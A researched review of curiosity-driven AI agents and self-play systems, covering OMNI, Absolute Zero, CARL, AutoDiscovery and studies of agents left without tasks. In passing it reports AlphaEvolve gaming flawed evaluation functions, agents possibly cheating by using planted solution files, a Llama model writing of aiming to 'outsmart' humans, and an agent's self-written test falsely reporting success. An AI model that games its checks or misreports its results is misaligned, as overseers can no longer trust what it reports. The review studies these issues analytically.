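| How the agent chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
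|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI rarely practised the boring tasks but learned to do more of them than the agent that followed progress alone, presumably because skills carried over from other tasks. However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and most people would agree with them about counting wood. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise obvious repetition, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could spot a promising question people had overlooked.

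OMNI went further in a simulated kitchen, where the language model GPT-4 both invented the tasks and wrote the code that tested for success. The agent learned more tasks this way than by practising randomly generated ones. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple or open the fridge, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife. The success test checked that the agent had seen the potato, then the knife, and that the potato was then sliced, but not that the knife had done the slicing. This hardly matters in a simulator, but whoever writes the test determines what the agent learns to do.

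A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has the language model write the code for the environment as well as the task. It then has the model judge whether each new task is interestingly different from the most similar ones in an archive. This second check helps because the whole archive doesn't fit into the model's input, and because models are often better at evaluating ideas than at coming up with good ones.

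### Absolute Zero

In OMNI, one network picks the tasks and another learns to do them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave both jobs to the same language model. As the proposer, it writes short programs in the programming language Python. As the solver, it has to work out a missing piece in one of three kinds of puzzle:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
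- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program.

Python checks the answers by running the code. It also weeds out proposals that crash, use forbidden software packages or give different outputs when run twice. The solver gets 1 point for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate over several attempts:

reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − success rate otherwise

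The proposer receives no reward for a task that the solver always or never solves, and a reward of 0.75 for a task that the solver solves a quarter of the time.

Taken literally, the formula favours the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, so a success rate of 0.25 earns more than 0.5, although Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. In practice, the best choice is closer to the middle, because the solver will probably fail every attempt at an extremely hard task, and the proposer then gets nothing. With eight attempts per task, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the solver's true chance of success.

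| Solver's true chance of success | Reward if measured exactly | Average reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best task for the proposer is then one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

The researchers trained several small language models this way. The best 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size. That earlier model was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. The new model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the tasks it had set itself were about code. Larger models improved more than smaller ones.

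Training the model to ask better questions contributed surprisingly little. When the researchers rewarded another 7-billion-parameter model only for solving tasks and used prompting alone to have it write them, the overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell further, to 43.8, when the model no longer saw examples of its earlier tasks, which it normally received with an instruction to write something different. In this system, variety seems to have mattered more than training the model to judge difficulty.

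The researchers also reported that a version based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B occasionally produced worrying passages in its written reasoning. In one, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". The proposer's job is to write puzzles that a solver usually gets wrong, so the sentence may only be a melodramatic description of that job. One passage can't show that the model had a lasting aim. Still, nothing in the training would have discouraged it, because the rewards depended only on difficulty, correct answers and format. The researchers say that they did not address how to manage such a system safely, and that it still needs oversight.

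"Zero data" means that nobody supplied the model with practice problems or answers. It had learned from human text before this training began. People chose the three kinds of puzzle, wrote the prompts and filters, and provided Python as a judge the model could not influence. They also supplied one starting program, which returned its input unchanged, though the researchers say the model could have started without it.

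The judge is especially important. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that self-play of this kind collapses if the system doesn't filter its training data or tie its rewards to something real. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) examined a similar system, R-Zero, which rewards the proposer according to how much the solver's answers agree with each other. The variety of its questions stopped growing early in training, and standard measures of diversity did not detect this. Blocking part of the proposer's vocabulary kept the questions varied. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that in fields where no program can check the answers, even the difficulty of a question is hard to define, and proposers drift towards tidy, familiar tasks.

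### CARL's experiments on self-organizing patterns

For research questions, an experiment can replace the judge. In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built an autotelic agent called CARL that experiments on Lenia, a simulated grid of cells that can form lifelike patterns. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1, which grows if the weighted sum of its neighbours is close to a certain number and shrinks if it isn't. Under some versions of this rule, compact patterns called *solitons* keep their shape and often glide across the grid. They are hard to control. Cvjetko and colleagues show that the same kind of random disturbance can change a soliton's direction, dissolve it, make it explode across the grid or transform it into a new one.

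Earlier exploration programs, such as the one in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), also generated their own goals, but they set the starting conditions and then watched. CARL intervenes as the pattern develops. At each step it can raise or lower the values in a small disc, or do nothing. At the start of an episode, it draws three things at random: a version of Lenia's rule, a target for the grid's total mass (the sum of all the cell values), and a price for each intervention. Its reward at each step is

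r = −√(|mass − target| / number of cells) − price, if it intervened

The grid has 4,096 cells, so with a penalty of 0.1 per intervention, intervening once lowers the reward as much as being 41 units of mass off target for one step. Sustaining an unstable pattern by intervening at all 150 steps of an episode would lose 15 points. A soliton of the right mass needs no interventions to sustain it. CARL therefore learned to make solitons, even though it isn't directly rewarded for them.

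To test the results, the researchers let each final pattern run for 5,000 more steps without CARL. CARL had produced solitons more often, and under more versions of the rule, than agents that acted at random or simply added and removed mass. When the target mass was high, it sometimes made several solitons whose masses added up to the target. It also found solitons under rules it had never been trained on, though its success varied a lot between them.

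A second agent learned to steer solitons. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment with the target direction, it averaged 0.91 with familiar solitons and directions, and 0.76 when both were new. Although the agent had practised on goals nobody asked for, people could still guide a soliton through a maze by changing the agent's goal as the soliton moved. Collisions with the walls sometimes destroyed the soliton.

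The researchers hand-picked the 85 versions of the rule used in training, all known to support solitons, and defined the goal space, the interventions and the reward. CARL draws its goals at random from ranges the researchers fixed, rather than choosing them by learning progress. Cvjetko and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of goals reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia, and suggest intrinsic rewards as one way to rely less on that intuition.

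### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give a language model a dataset and no research question. The model proposes an experiment, states a hypothesis about the result, writes the code for the statistical analysis and interprets the output. A hypothesis earns a reward if testing it shifts the model's belief.

The researchers measure belief by asking the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the result. *Bayesian surprise* is the information gain between the two sets of beliefs. In a simplified case with only two possibilities, true and false, suppose the model gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 before the test and 0.2 after it. The surprise is

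0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) = −0.4 + 1.6 = 1.2 bits

If the probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 instead, the surprise is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 bits

The original system was stricter than this. It gave a reward of 1 if the average belief crossed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 earned no reward. It also pooled the answers from before and after the test. If 24 of the model's 30 answers were "true" beforehand, no more than 6 of 30 could be "true" afterwards for the belief to count as shifted.

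The researchers pooled the answers because new evidence too easily overrides the model's earlier estimate. In one check, the model gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its estimate dropped to 0.51, about what it would be without any prior knowledge. Pooling the answers gave 0.74. In February 2026, the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in average belief, because many hypotheses near the threshold contained useful information.

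AutoDiscovery decides what to test next by arranging its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on a chain of earlier results. It favours branches that have produced many surprises, but adds a bonus for branches it has seldom visited. The researchers allowed 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other ways of searching, and did best on 17 of the datasets.

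Surprising a language model is only useful if the result also surprises people. When the reward was Bayesian surprise, annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field found about 67 per cent of the discoveries surprising. The researchers also tried asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was interesting, much as OMNI does, and rewarding the answer "yes". People found only 15 per cent of those results surprising, but they rated the discoveries about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had produced them.

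A search for surprises will also pick up mistakes, since a faulty analysis that contradicts a sound belief earns the same reward as a discovery. In a sample from one dataset, annotators judged about 98 per cent of the experiments valid and correctly carried out. But even a correct test can mislead. In most of the surprises, the data didn't support a hypothesis that the model had predicted they would, which can happen to a true hypothesis if the dataset is too small. With hundreds of tests on the same data, some results will be flukes, and people would need to repeat the surprising ones on fresh data before believing them.

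AutoDiscovery's language model does not learn from its discoveries, so a new run starts with the old beliefs. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word "curious" for systems that, among other things, retain what they learn. AutoDiscovery chooses its own hypotheses, but people choose the datasets, set the number of tests and prompt it for creative experiments. They also decided that a good question is one whose answer changes the model's belief.

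## Are today's language-model agents curious?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools in repeated steps. It might run a command, read the output and decide what to run next. Developers often describe such agents as exploring or even curious. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because current agents only draw varied samples from a fixed distribution.

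### The fixed-distribution argument

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes in its *context*, which is all the text it currently has to work with, and calculates a probability for every possible next token:

p(next token | context; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Suppose a language model controls the kitchen robot and finds that the left-hand handle opens the dishwasher. This discovery goes into the context, so the robot may act differently from then on. But the weights haven't changed, so the same context would have produced the same probabilities the day before.

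Programmers can make an agent's behaviour more varied by raising the *temperature*, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance. They can also generate several plans and keep the best, or have a program look up documents and add them to the context. These methods change the function's input or how the agent samples from its output, but not the function itself. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration, in contrast to model-level adaptation, in which the system updates whatever it uses to predict its environment. Further training changes the weights, but developers usually do it before release, so it can't respond to what the agent has just seen.

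Some methods called "curiosity" don't concern the environment. One training method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, gives a model a bonus for responses to which the model assigns a low probability. A robot trained this way might describe the dishwasher in increasingly unusual words without learning how it works.

### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues propose five conditions for calling an agent curious, and a behavioural test for all but the last. Applied to the kitchen robot, they look like this:

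| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions | The robot predicts what a button will do before pressing it, and researchers score the prediction |
| Update from interaction | The predictions improve during the episode because of what the agent observes | After some practice, the robot makes better predictions about new cases than a robot that had no practice |
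| Act to learn | The agent chooses actions for what it expects to learn | Given two equally good ways to make coffee, the robot prefers the more informative one, and stops preferring it when researchers remove the drive to learn |
| Retain the improvement | The improvement outlasts the context | The robot still predicts well after researchers clear its context, but not after they also wipe its stored memory |
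| Choose what to investigate | The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject people have given it. If it also meets the fifth, it is an open-ended curious agent.

The paper gives the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that isn't curious generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each one predicts for the experiments it could run, and picks the most informative experiment.

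Researchers can check whether some systems meet the conditions by reading their designs. The tests are for other systems, where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a neural network. Until somebody tests such a system, Amayuelas and colleagues would say only that nobody has shown it is curious, not that it isn't.

### Agents that explore without scoring their predictions

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that plays *Minecraft* using GPT-4. Its prompt sets the general aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 proposes each task based on what the agent is carrying, what is nearby and what it has already done. GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task, and another copy of GPT-4 checks whether the program worked. The agent saves successful programs in a library for later use.

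Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. In a new world with an empty inventory, it completed all four test tasks on every attempt, while the earlier agents completed none.

Although Voyager's behavior looks a lot like curiosity, Voyager has no signal for which task would teach it the most, because it stores ways of doing things rather than predictions about what will happen, and it has no component that scores predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that it doesn't act to learn. But GPT-4 might make such predictions internally when it proposes a task, so by their own rule, they should label that part of the system "not demonstrated".

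In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent write itself a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt. The agent usually kept one to three of these notes for later attempts. In a text-based household simulation, with tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds. Without the notes, the agent often acted as if it were holding something it had never picked up. The notes eliminated nearly all of these errors, but they served only to complete the assigned task, and the agent had no reason to keep exploring once it had finished.

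*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) automated much more of the research process. People supply a broad direction in machine learning and a small working program. The system proposes ideas, rates each one for interest, novelty and feasibility, runs experiments and writes a paper, for less than $15 per paper. It also revises its plan after each result, for up to five rounds. However, rating an idea as interesting is different from predicting an experiment's result and then checking the prediction.

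*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to mathematical problems. The system keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution. Language models modify the programs, and an evaluator scores the results. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user writes both the problem statement and the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't change. AlphaEvolve selects programs for their scores, not for what it could learn from them.

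Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve have made great progress and choose their own subgoals, but they object that people still decide what counts as success. To meet the fifth condition, an agent would have to formulate the problem itself, for example by proposing its own evaluation function.

### WorldLLM and SENSEI

Two systems come much closer to being curious. One is *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), which divides investigation among three components. A language model, the predictor, estimates what each action will do, using a list of hypotheses in its prompt. A second language model rewrites the hypotheses, and the system tends to keep versions that make the latest observations more probable. A small neural network chooses the actions and gets a reward whenever the predictor does badly.

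The system explored a text game in which water makes seeds grow, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore and two grown plants feed a big one. When something grew, the predictor's top three guesses never included the correct result without hypotheses. With hypotheses, they included it in 74 per cent of cases for plants and 29 per cent for big herbivores, but only 2 per cent for small ones. A version that rewarded learning progress did far worse. It spent most of its time walking from object to object, and its hypotheses explained little besides that movement.

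Amayuelas and colleagues count WorldLLM as meeting the first four conditions, though it meets the fourth only weakly. It revises its hypotheses using only the most recent observations, so it can lose earlier discoveries. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, the predictor's accuracy on everything that grows fell back to zero. Prediction error may also have worked so well as a reward because complicated events had longer descriptions, which were harder to predict. In a game with a faulty light, the same reward could bring back the noisy-TV problem.

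In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of images, asked which was more interesting, and trained a reward function on its answers. A reinforcement-learning agent with its own world model used this reward to explore. It mainly looked for interesting situations until it found one, then gave more weight to actions whose results it was uncertain about.

In the dungeon game *MiniHack*, SENSEI completed tasks more often than an agent driven by uncertainty alone, even though neither was rewarded for completing them. SENSEI also relied on uncertainty. When the researchers removed it, the agent took a key to a locked chest and then hovered there, because standing beside the chest with the key already scored as interesting and opening it would have ended the episode. In a robot-arm simulation, SENSEI handled most objects more often than the agents it was compared with,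 one of which mostly stretched its arm.

SENSEI stores what it learns in the weights of its world model, but it uses GPT-4 only before exploration begins. WorldLLM also leaves the choice of actions to a small separate network. In both systems, the language model predicts or judges while an older kind of reinforcement learner explores. Amayuelas and colleagues think AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions, but it too uses a separate search procedure to decide which hypotheses to pursue.

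### Learning within the context window

WorldLLM also shows a weakness in the fixed-distribution argument. Although the weights of its language models never change, its predictions improve, and they do so only because the text in the prompt changes.

A fixed function can learn from its input. Suppose a program predicts whether the coffee machine will beep using this formula:

p(beep) = (beeps so far + 1) / (presses so far + 2)

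The prediction starts at 0.5. If the machine beeps every time, the prediction rises to 0.67 after one press and 0.9 after eight, although the formula never changes. Similarly, examples in a language model's context can improve its predictions without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. So an agent may predict its environment far better after an hour of exploring than when it started.

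Amayuelas and colleagues accept much of this. They grant that in-context learning can satisfy the first two conditions, but say it can't satisfy the next two by itself. Predicting better doesn't make an agent choose actions to improve its predictions further, and the improvement is lost when the observations drop out of the context. They add that no change in prompting or sampling can solve either problem.

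That last claim seems too strong. A user could tell an agent to list competing hypotheses, predict the results of several experiments under each one, run the most informative experiment and save its conclusions in a file. This is what the curious agent in the new-material example does. An agent given these instructions might pass all four tests, but the paper doesn't report trying them on any agent.

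Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, investigated whether a model with fixed weights can provide a curiosity reward. They proposed rewarding an observation for how much it helps the model predict everything that comes later:

C = Σ [log₂ p(later observation | full history) − log₂ p(later observation | history without this one)]

where the sum covers all the later observations. Take again the extractor-fan switch, which the robot thinks equally likely to work always or never. The robot presses it, the fan starts, and some time later the robot presses it again. If the program hides the result of the earlier press, the model gives the fan a probability of 0.5 of starting. With that result visible, the probability is 1. The earlier press therefore earns log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, which is exactly its information gain. If the robot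 had never touched the switch again, it would have earned nothing, so the method works best over long episodes.

The reward becomes misleading when what happens next depends on the current situation. If the robot drops a spoon, the spoon lands somewhere random. Seeing where it landed helps the model predict the next camera image, so the robot earns a reward even though it has learned nothing about how the kitchen works. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such a model's predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment.

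The bias disappears if each result depends only on the action and on hidden facts that stay the same. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, the feedback depends only on the guess and the secret code. The researchers trained a small network to predict the feedback, froze its weights and used its predictions to train a separate policy that made the guesses. They then added a colour that made the feedback unreliable. A policy rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while one trained with the new reward still did well.

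A frozen model can thus help produce an agent that acts to learn. But the policy learned this behavior in training, and both networks were small and built for the game. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models are often poor at the probability estimates their method needs. The context window also limits how much information an agent can accumulate, and predictions improve less and less as the context grows.

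### Agents that overlook the answer

An agent can't learn much from its surroundings if it ignores what it finds there. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether agents use what they find by planting complete solutions where the agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), the agent's working folder contained a file called "solution.sh". In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

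The researchers counted a solution as found if it appeared in the agent's context, and as used if the agent issued any command that mentioned it, even just to read it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which this happened:

| Model | Terminal-Bench: found / used | AppWorld: found / used | SWE-Bench: found / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 / 37 | 98 / 0.5 | 98 / 17 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 / 50 | 100 / 0.3 | 53 / 6 |
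| Command A Reasoning, with extra training on command-line tasks | 80 / 50 | 91 / 6 | 94 / 15 |

Engländer and colleagues say that in most runs, even under the best conditions, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This holds on AppWorld and SWE-Bench, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A Reasoning used the solution in roughly 63 per cent of the runs in which they found it. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, so today's best agents may do better.

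It identifies three main factors: the agent's tools, how much it reasons and what it was trained on. With a file editor as well as the command line, gpt-oss-120b solved more SWE-Bench tasks but used the planted solutions in 11 per cent of runs instead of 17. More reasoning raised its use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 per cent, but the rate on AppWorld stayed near zero. Training Command A Reasoning specifically on AppWorld tasks made it more likely to succeed there on a single attempt. But it used the AppWorld solutions less often than the version trained on a broader range of tasks, and solved slightly fewer tasks when given ten attempts.

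Telling gpt-oss-120b to explore and to investigate every file it discovered also raised its use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 23 to 37 per cent. The same instruction raised its success rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40 to 44.5 per cent.

### Curiosity or cheating?

An agent that finds a solution to its task but doesn't use it may be honest rather than incurious. To check for such restraint, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in these runs. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5 per cent in which an agent preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, more than 96 per cent of these runs contained no mention of the solution. The agents might have had reasons they didn't write down, but it seems more likely that they didn't recognise the solution as relevant. They were able to use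 it, since gpt-oss-120b did so in 95 per cent of runs when told to.

Using a solution doesn't prove curiosity either. In the main Terminal-Bench runs, the prompt included an instruction to investigate every file, so an agent that opened the solution was following instructions. The measure also doesn't distinguish between reading the file and running it. An agent that runs the file without reading it may get full marks without learning anything. A curious agent would want to know what was in the file, and after reading it could tell the user that someone had left the answer there.

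Exploiting a flaw doesn't take curiosity. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes produces programs that get a high score by exploiting flaws in the evaluation function, for example by returning an unexpected type of data, which is plainly not what the user wanted. Whether a user would welcome a planted solution depends on why they set the task. A programmer who asks for a bug fix would probably be glad to hear that a colleague had already written one, but someone using the same task to test the agent would not.

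### A dispute about words and about abilities

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Engländer and colleagues define environmental curiosity as recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. Amayuelas and colleagues define curiosity as acting to improve one's predictions, following the research tradition of Schmidhuber, a co-author of their paper. An agent could use every planted solution and still not be curious in this second sense, because it would be working for the task's reward. The argument over fixed weights is also largely about definitions, since Amayuelas and colleagues accept that predictions can improve while the weights stay the same, as happens in their own best example.

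The third and fourth conditions, however, concern what agents can do, so experiments could settle whether agents meet them. Researchers could offer an agent two equally useful actions and see whether it prefers the more informative one without being told to. They could also clear its context overnight and check whether its predictions are still better than the day before. If an agent passed both tests, it would matter little that its weights had never changed.

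## What do AI agents do when nobody gives them a task?

Researchers can look for curiosity in a language-model agent by putting it somewhere new, giving it no task and watching what it does. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did this with thirteen agents on a simulated island. Other researchers have left agents alone with only a memory and a chat window, or with a folder of office files, and the agents behaved very differently.

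### Thirty hours on an island

The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. If the rock lands hard enough, extra cubes appear. An agent gets the position, size and colour of everything as text, and it has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has no score and no way to win.

Each agent was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 running in the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. A program started it with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, the program sent "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour, the program cleared the agent's context and restored the island to its original state. The agent kept only its folder, which held one file for what had happened, another for what it had learned, and any programs it had written.

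Over thirty hours, the agents stacked cubes into towers, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground and invented sports. Agent 9 arranged ten blocks as bowling pins and threw the rock at them. It mounted the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop. After it accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Some agents also spent time doing nothing and answered each automatic message with only a full stop.

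Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour counts as play, though they leave open whether the agents enjoyed it. They point to four typical features of play: invented rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the player readily changes or drops. A language model searched the records of the thirteen runs and found 495 episodes with at least one of these features.

In one episode, Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, and the program reported ten successful cycles out of ten. The agent recorded the achievement and built a monument to it. It then tried fifty cycles, and the program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw should have kept a block in the air for about 2.6 seconds, so the program must have been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. The agent noticed this, cancelled its record and did ten proper cycles in 30.7 seconds.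 Agents that set their own goals often write their own tests of success too, and if this one had stopped at ten cycles, the false record would have stayed in its memory.

### How far the runs diverged

All thirteen agents had the same model, instructions and island, but they soon behaved differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Three stacked a column of blocks to get there, and five used the rock as a step. Four agents built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It spent most of its time drawing figures with cubes, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat, and made one in each of 25 sessions in a row.

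A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs soon differ in small ways, and a memory file can make a small difference permanent. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts it by only about 0.02 metres, and added that "Climbing is a dead end". Other agents regularly climbed by jumping, but Agent 12 got its notes back at the start of every session, so it kept rereading its own advice not to try.

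### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent four goals and an hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same goals to thirteen new agents that were identical except for their empty memory files.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours' experience | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
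| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so an agent can build more only if it knows that throwing the rock produces cubes. One newcomer built two towers and said this was the maximum. The automatic message kept it going, so it fetched the rock for fun, noticed that a new block had appeared, and ended up with at least five towers.

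To check that the notes caused the better scores, the researchers deleted specific pieces of knowledge from three agents' files and ran each test five times. Without its notes on the rock, Agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, and its other scores didn't change. The agents' improvement therefore outlasted their context and depended on their stored memory, as Amayuelas and colleagues' fourth condition for curiosity requires.

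Some of the notes hurt the agents' performance. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, worse than any newcomer. Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this false belief from its notes, Agent 7's towers got significantly taller. The agents had instructions to correct disproven beliefs, but an agent that believes something won't work has little reason to test it again.

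All the tests took place on the same island, so they show that the agents learned about that island, but not that play made them more capable in general. The study also didn't include agents that spent thirty hours on assigned exercises, so we can't tell whether the agents learned more by choosing their own activities than they would have from a good set of tasks.

### A throw that the designers didn't know about

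The designers had put the cube-making rock on the island for the agents to discover, but the agents also found something the designers hadn't planned. In its sixth hour, Agent 1 jumped and threw a block straight up while it was still rising. It expected the block to reach a height of about 26, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suspected that the block had picked up some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block it threw while falling should reach less than the 19.55 it had reached with a throw standing still. It tried this, and the block reached 16.27.

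The island's code confirms the explanation:

block's velocity = throw speed × direction + 6 upwards + 0.35 × agent's velocity

An agent rising at 10 metres per second therefore adds 3.5 metres per second to the block's upward speed. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had added the last term when it wrote the island's code. The researchers hadn't asked for it and didn't know it was there.

Six of the thirteen agents made this discovery and backed it up with a test, the earliest in hour 5 and the latest in hour 23. Agent 1 took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with its notes intact, and 19 minutes without its notes on the technique. In the other test, however, it got more objects onto the Spire without those notes, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

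The agents were less careful about explanations than this example suggests. One compared measurements that weren't comparable and concluded that the ring flies further than other objects because its shape is aerodynamic, but the simulation has no aerodynamics.

### How spontaneous was it?

The agents had no assigned task, but they had a file called SOUL.md that included the text "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also described them as loving exploring and learning. An agent that explores after reading this may just be following instructions.

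Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file, using a system prompt that contained little more than the folder's location and the island's commands. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. A moderate effect could easily go undetected in five runs, but the file evidently wasn't necessary.

The memory file still encouraged experiments, with a request for techniques and a suggested label for untested hypotheses. The researchers had also introduced the hourly resets because agents otherwise became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. The agents chose their own activities, but the surrounding program did a lot to keep them active.

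Telling an agent to be curious wasn't enough either. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the same file but did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time organising their files and resting. These ten agents also used different coding assistants, so the models may not account for the whole difference. But the model clearly mattered when the assistant was the same. Over ten hours in Claude Code, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high on each feature of play as Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model.

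### Idle agents with nothing to explore

A year earlier, Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, had tried a much barer set-up. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied. The prompt described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it could do what it wanted. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run, and sorted the runs into three patterns:

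| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, one o3 agent chose ant colonies as its topic and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a chemical warning on bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it. It then found four bugs by tracing through the code step by step. An Opus 4.1 agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the question of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied the puzzle to itself.

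Szeider describes some of the models as deterministic, but three runs can't establish that. A model that philosophises in 70 per cent of its runs has about a one in three chance of doing so in all three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Szeider also ran all six models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which makes a model's runs more alike than usual. Even so, Grok 4 produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0.

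Many of these agents wrote about themselves, which isn't surprising given how little else they had to investigate. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond its session. That is mildly reassuring, but the runs were short and the agents had few ways to try.

### Agents that propose their own tasks

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave an agent an explicit step for inventing its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and could read and write files. If the user didn't give it a task, it had to write one for itself, solve it and save a summary for later runs. The prompt also told it to be curious.

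The agent solved its own tasks very well but chose them poorly. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for spotting perfect numbers and square numbers. These are typical exercises for beginner programmers, and Nachkov and colleagues think the agent chose them because they are common in the model's training data. The agent also repeated tasks, often because it hadn't recorded that it had finished them. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to save each one along with its actions and the outcome. It looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

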